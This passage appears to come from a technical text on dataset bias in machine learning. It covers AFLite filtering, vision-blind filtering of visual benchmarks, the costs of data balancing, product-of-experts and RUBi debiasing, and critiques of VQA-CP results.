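Sometimes there is no pool of replacements, and dataset makers can only delete items. AFLite, a method that first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), deletes those whose labels are easiest to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several existing datasets. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on a small part of the data, which is then set aside.
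2. Use this model to convert every remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the remaining data and test each one on the rest.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these tests in which the classifier got it right.
5. Delete the items with the highest scores and repeat from step 3.

The filter works without anyone specifying the clues. On SNLI, the strictest version reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. The table compares the accuracy (in percent) of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, when trained on this filtered set and on a random subset of the same size.

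| | Full SNLI | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains only a little of the fall in accuracy. AFLite removed much of what the hypothesis gives away, though the 48.5% accuracy from the hypothesis alone is still well above the third expected from guessing. The ten-point drop in human accuracy is a concern, and Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter may also remove items that are genuinely easy. Items with disputed labels are hard to predict, so they probably survive filtering more often, just as they tend to end up in SNLI's Hard set.

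Le Bras and colleagues also tested models on other datasets, because a lower score on the filtered data does not prove that the data teach a better rule. For these tests, they trained models on 182,000 SNLI pairs kept by a milder filter. One test, HANS, has sentence pairs that share many words although the first sentence does not imply the second. On one kind of HANS item, accuracy was 46.3% after training on the filtered data, 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. On most of the other tests, the filtered and full datasets gave similar results.

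For images, deleting training data clearly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The best network trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset. AFLite's selection was therefore slightly more useful than a random one, but the images it discarded were useful too.

### Filtering with blind models

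Makers of visual benchmarks can delete questions that language models answer without the picture. MMStar's makers did this before choosing 1,500 questions by hand. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports that these questions came from six older datasets, including ScienceQA, where a text-only model could solve more than half of the questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that the best of 16 vision-language models scored below 60% on MMStar at its release.

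MMMU-Pro began the same way, by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models answered correctly. How well such a filter works depends on the models used to run it. GPT-5.1 later answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro without the images, and lucky guesses explain only part of that score. B-Clean, the filter proposed by Asadi and colleagues, therefore uses the models being compared, so the remaining questions differ from one comparison to the next.

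Brown and colleagues turned their Test-set Stress-Test into a filter called Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP). It deletes a batch of the questions whose answers are easiest to predict from the text, then must repeat the test on the rest because each deletion changes how common the remaining answers are.

Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased with separate handwritten filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench, the benchmark about objects in videos of rooms, and not with IBP, despite the dataset's name. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, using statistics such as how often an option is correct. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on questions from the same templates, along with results for IBP at nearly the same rate of removal. Dashes mark scores that Brown and colleagues do not report.

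| Questions | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| IBP within each question type | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| Random removal | – | – | about 12.4 |

The fall from 44.7% to 32.0% would mean little alone, since the filters targeted questions with predictable answers. But deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the wider gap depends on which questions the filters removed. The hand-written filters did better than IBP. When IBP ranked all the multiple-choice questions as one group and all the numerical questions as another, and removed only a fifth of the benchmark, the gap did not change.

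The gap also widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a video model specialised in spatial reasoning. For the other five models, it changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points. These models started with lower blind scores, so they may have relied less on the patterns that the filters removed.

MMMU served as a second control because text-only training had revealed few learnable patterns in it. IBP removed 100 of MMMU's 900 questions, and another model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for removing 100 questions at random. Brown and colleagues call this control weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

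### The costs of removing data

VSI-Bench-Debiased tests a different mix of skills from the original. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate benchmark. They did not train a text-only model on the remaining questions, so nobody has checked whether the deletions created new patterns.

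Different filters also remove different questions. Brown and colleagues compared a filter based on a language model with one based on a simpler classifier that used handcrafted features. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one method removed, both removed only 68. The researchers conclude that there is no single correct version of the pruned benchmark.

Deleting training examples also leaves models less to learn from. *When More is Less* (2023) examined models trained on scans from two hospitals, where the hospital can be predictive of the disease, as it was for pneumonia. Making the disease equally common in both hospitals' scans often, but not always, improved results for the worst-served group of patients. Balancing helped more consistently in comparisons that held the amount of data constant, so some of the failures came from discarding scans rather than from balancing.

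Schwartz and Stanovsky make a more general argument against balancing. They begin with a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases without learning how negation works, and would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

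Balancing pairs of words as well as single words would remove more shortcuts, but it would also remove information the task needs. For example, "not bad" would have to appear equally often in positive and negative texts, so a model could not learn from the data what the phrase means. If dataset makers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts and preserve the task, and whether any method could find it.

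This argument needs some adjustment for visual questions, because balancing all the text in VQA v2 would still leave the task possible, with the picture determining the answer. Ideally, balancing would remove the information about the answer that the text provides alone and keep what the text and picture provide together. However, some rules that combine the two are also shortcuts, and balancing every combination of words and visual features would again make the task impossible.

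Their second objection applies to both pictures and text. People often have to guess from incomplete information, and general knowledge gives them a reasonable default. Schwartz and Stanovsky's examples include knowing who the current president of the United States is and that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Removing such regularities from a dataset stops a model from learning the default. They accept that balancing can reduce some harmful correlations, but argue that models should also learn to abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient.

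Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a text-only model can estimate their size accurately. The model is using real knowledge about dishwashers, but questions about their size are a poor test of whether it can measure one in a video. A filter that removes objects close to the average size of their category leaves the unusual ones, so guessing the typical size works less well on the filtered data than it would in a real kitchen.

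This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a test of vision, provided nobody treats the filtered score as accuracy in real homes. There is less reason to delete such items from training data, because a deployed model should know how large dishwashers usually are. For the test, Brown and colleagues also suggest the less drastic option of choosing objects so that sizes vary within each category.

### Training alongside a text-only model

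Another approach leaves the data unchanged and reduces what the main model gains from the text clue. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer first train a bias model that receives only the clue, for instance the question without the picture. They then train the main model together with it. A product of experts multiplies their probabilities:

p̂(y) = p(y | T, V) × b(y | T) / Σ p(y′ | T, V) × b(y′ | T)

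Here, p is the main model's probability for answer y, b is the bias model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Training adjusts only the main model, to maximize the combined probability p̂ of the correct answer. At test time, the researchers use p alone.

The invented horse pictures show why this works. There are 90 pictures of riding and 10 of leading, so the bias model gives "riding" a probability of 0.9. Suppose the main model starts at 0.5 for each answer. In ordinary training, its error is then 0.5 on every picture. The riding pictures push it towards "riding" by a total of 90 × 0.5 = 45, and the leading pictures push it towards "leading" by only 10 × 0.5 = 5, so it quickly learns to answer "riding" for any horse.

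With the product of experts, the combined probability of "riding" starts at 0.9, so the error is 0.1 for each riding picture and 0.9 for each leading picture. The total errors for the 90 riding pictures (90 × 0.1 = 9) and the 10 leading pictures (10 × 0.9 = 9) are now equal and pull the main model in opposite directions, so they cancel out. Training no longer moves the main model toward either answer based on the word "horse", and only features of the picture can reduce the remaining errors.

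The formula can also be interpreted using Bayes' rule. If the text and the picture are independent once the action is known, the bias model supplies the odds of 9 to 1 from the text, and the main model learns how much the picture itself favours riding or leading. Used alone, the main model will give each action a probability of 50% when the photograph is too blurred to tell. This is right for a balanced test set, but it ignores useful information in a collection where nine out of ten people with horses are riding.

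Learned-Mixin, from the same paper by Clark and colleagues, lets the main model adjust the bias model's influence on each item. It raises b to a learned power g, which is at least zero, before multiplying. With g = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and with g = 0 the bias model has no influence. Because the network could avoid the correction by learning g = 0, one version adds a penalty to discourage this.

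RUBi, by Cadène and colleagues (2019), trains a question-only branch at the same time as the main model. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer during training. This reduces the error when the question already suggests the right answer, so the item has less influence, and increases the error when the question suggests a wrong one. RUBi removes the question-only branch before testing.

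All three methods require developers to decide in advance which part of the input contains the clue. Le Bras and colleagues make this point about similar methods for text and contrast those methods with AFLite, which can remove items whose clues nobody has identified. A question-only bias model cannot represent the racket rule for "tennis", because that rule also depends on an object in the picture.

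### What success on VQA-CP meant

Researchers evaluated many of these methods on VQA-CP, which Agrawal and colleagues created in 2018 by re-splitting the VQA data so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that has learned to give the common training answers will do badly on the test set. Clark and colleagues reported a 12-point gain on VQA-CP.

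A model can get a high score without using the pictures. If 90% of the horse pictures in the training set show riding and 90% of those in the test set show leading, someone who knows this can score 90% by always answering "leading". A training method that suppresses common answers too strongly could accidentally produce a model that does the same.

Teney and colleagues (2020) found this problem in practice. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, they report that most published methods relied on knowing how VQA-CP was built, and often reversed the usual training answers. Researchers had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models. Very simple methods, including one that produced answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question. This fits Gat and colleagues' finding that nearly all of CSS's success came from a changed mix of answers.

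Teney and colleagues also objected that, to check performance on ordinary data, researchers usually retrained the method on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced, and tested it there. Retraining hides how much the correction reduces accuracy on ordinary data. A fair comparison would test the model trained on VQA-CP, without retraining, on new questions with the same usual answers as its training set. A model that has learned to use pictures should do well on both this test and the VQA-CP test, but one that has only learned to avoid common answers will do badly when those answers are usually right.

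Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined a different family of methods in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, which encourage a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant to the question. These methods had produced large gains on VQA-CP, but using random or irrelevant regions instead produced similar gains. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra training objective kept the model from fitting the usual answers too closely. A simpler penalty that needed no human guidance did almost as well.

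This second critique does not apply directly to RUBi or Learned-Mixin, which were not presented as ways to direct a model to the right region. But it shows that a better score on shifted data is weak evidence for the proposed explanation of why a method works. A control that keeps the procedure but removes the part thought to cause the improvement, for example by replacing relevant regions with random ones, is much more informative.

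### Newer methods for vision-language models

Current vision-language models have already learned from large amounts of text, so a bias model trained on one dataset captures only some of the shortcuts they might use. Kulgod and colleagues tried a simpler method with their driving questions. Early in training, they removed the answer options from many questions so the model had to write the answer itself, which was meant to keep it from learning to compare options. They gradually put the options back as training continued.

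The table gives accuracy in percent on the questions with borrowed distractors. The last column covers only questions without the "agent not visible" option.

| Training | With video | With video, options shuffled | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision parts frozen, ordinary | 75.7 | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| Vision parts frozen, options dropped | 77.3 | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| All parts trained, ordinary | 88.1 | 84.4 | 29.5 |
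| All parts trained, options dropped | 92.1 | 87.6 | 29.9 |

Kulgod and colleagues conclude that dropping options makes the model more accurate and less sensitive to both shuffled options and missing video. The accuracy claim holds in both comparisons, but the other two are doubtful. When the vision parts were frozen, shuffling the options lowered accuracy by 9.3 points with ordinary training and 6.5 with dropped options. When the whole model was trained, the drops were 3.7 and 4.5 points respectively. The blind score rose slightly in both cases, although the method was meant to lower it.

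The best evidence for dropping options comes from training all parts of the model. Accuracy with the video rose by 4.0 points and the blind score by only 0.4, so most of the gain must depend on the video. But the distractors had already been cleaned, so the experiment does not show whether the method would protect a model from the original, flawed ones. As with the regions in Shrestha's study, a control would help explain the gain. For example, dropping options at a constant rate would show whether the gradual schedule matters.

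The same comparison is useful for any fine-tuning. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on template questions, its score on the original VSI-Bench rose almost as much without the video as with it. Even on VSI-Bench-Debiased, the score rose 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so two thirds of the apparent improvement was available from text alone.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, needs the same check. *MIRL* (2026) guides reinforcement learning with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and includes MMStar among its benchmarks. Text-only training has raised a small language model's MMStar score by 5.4 points, so a gain of that size would not by itself show that a model uses images better. To show that, the trained model's score with the image has to rise by more than its score without it.
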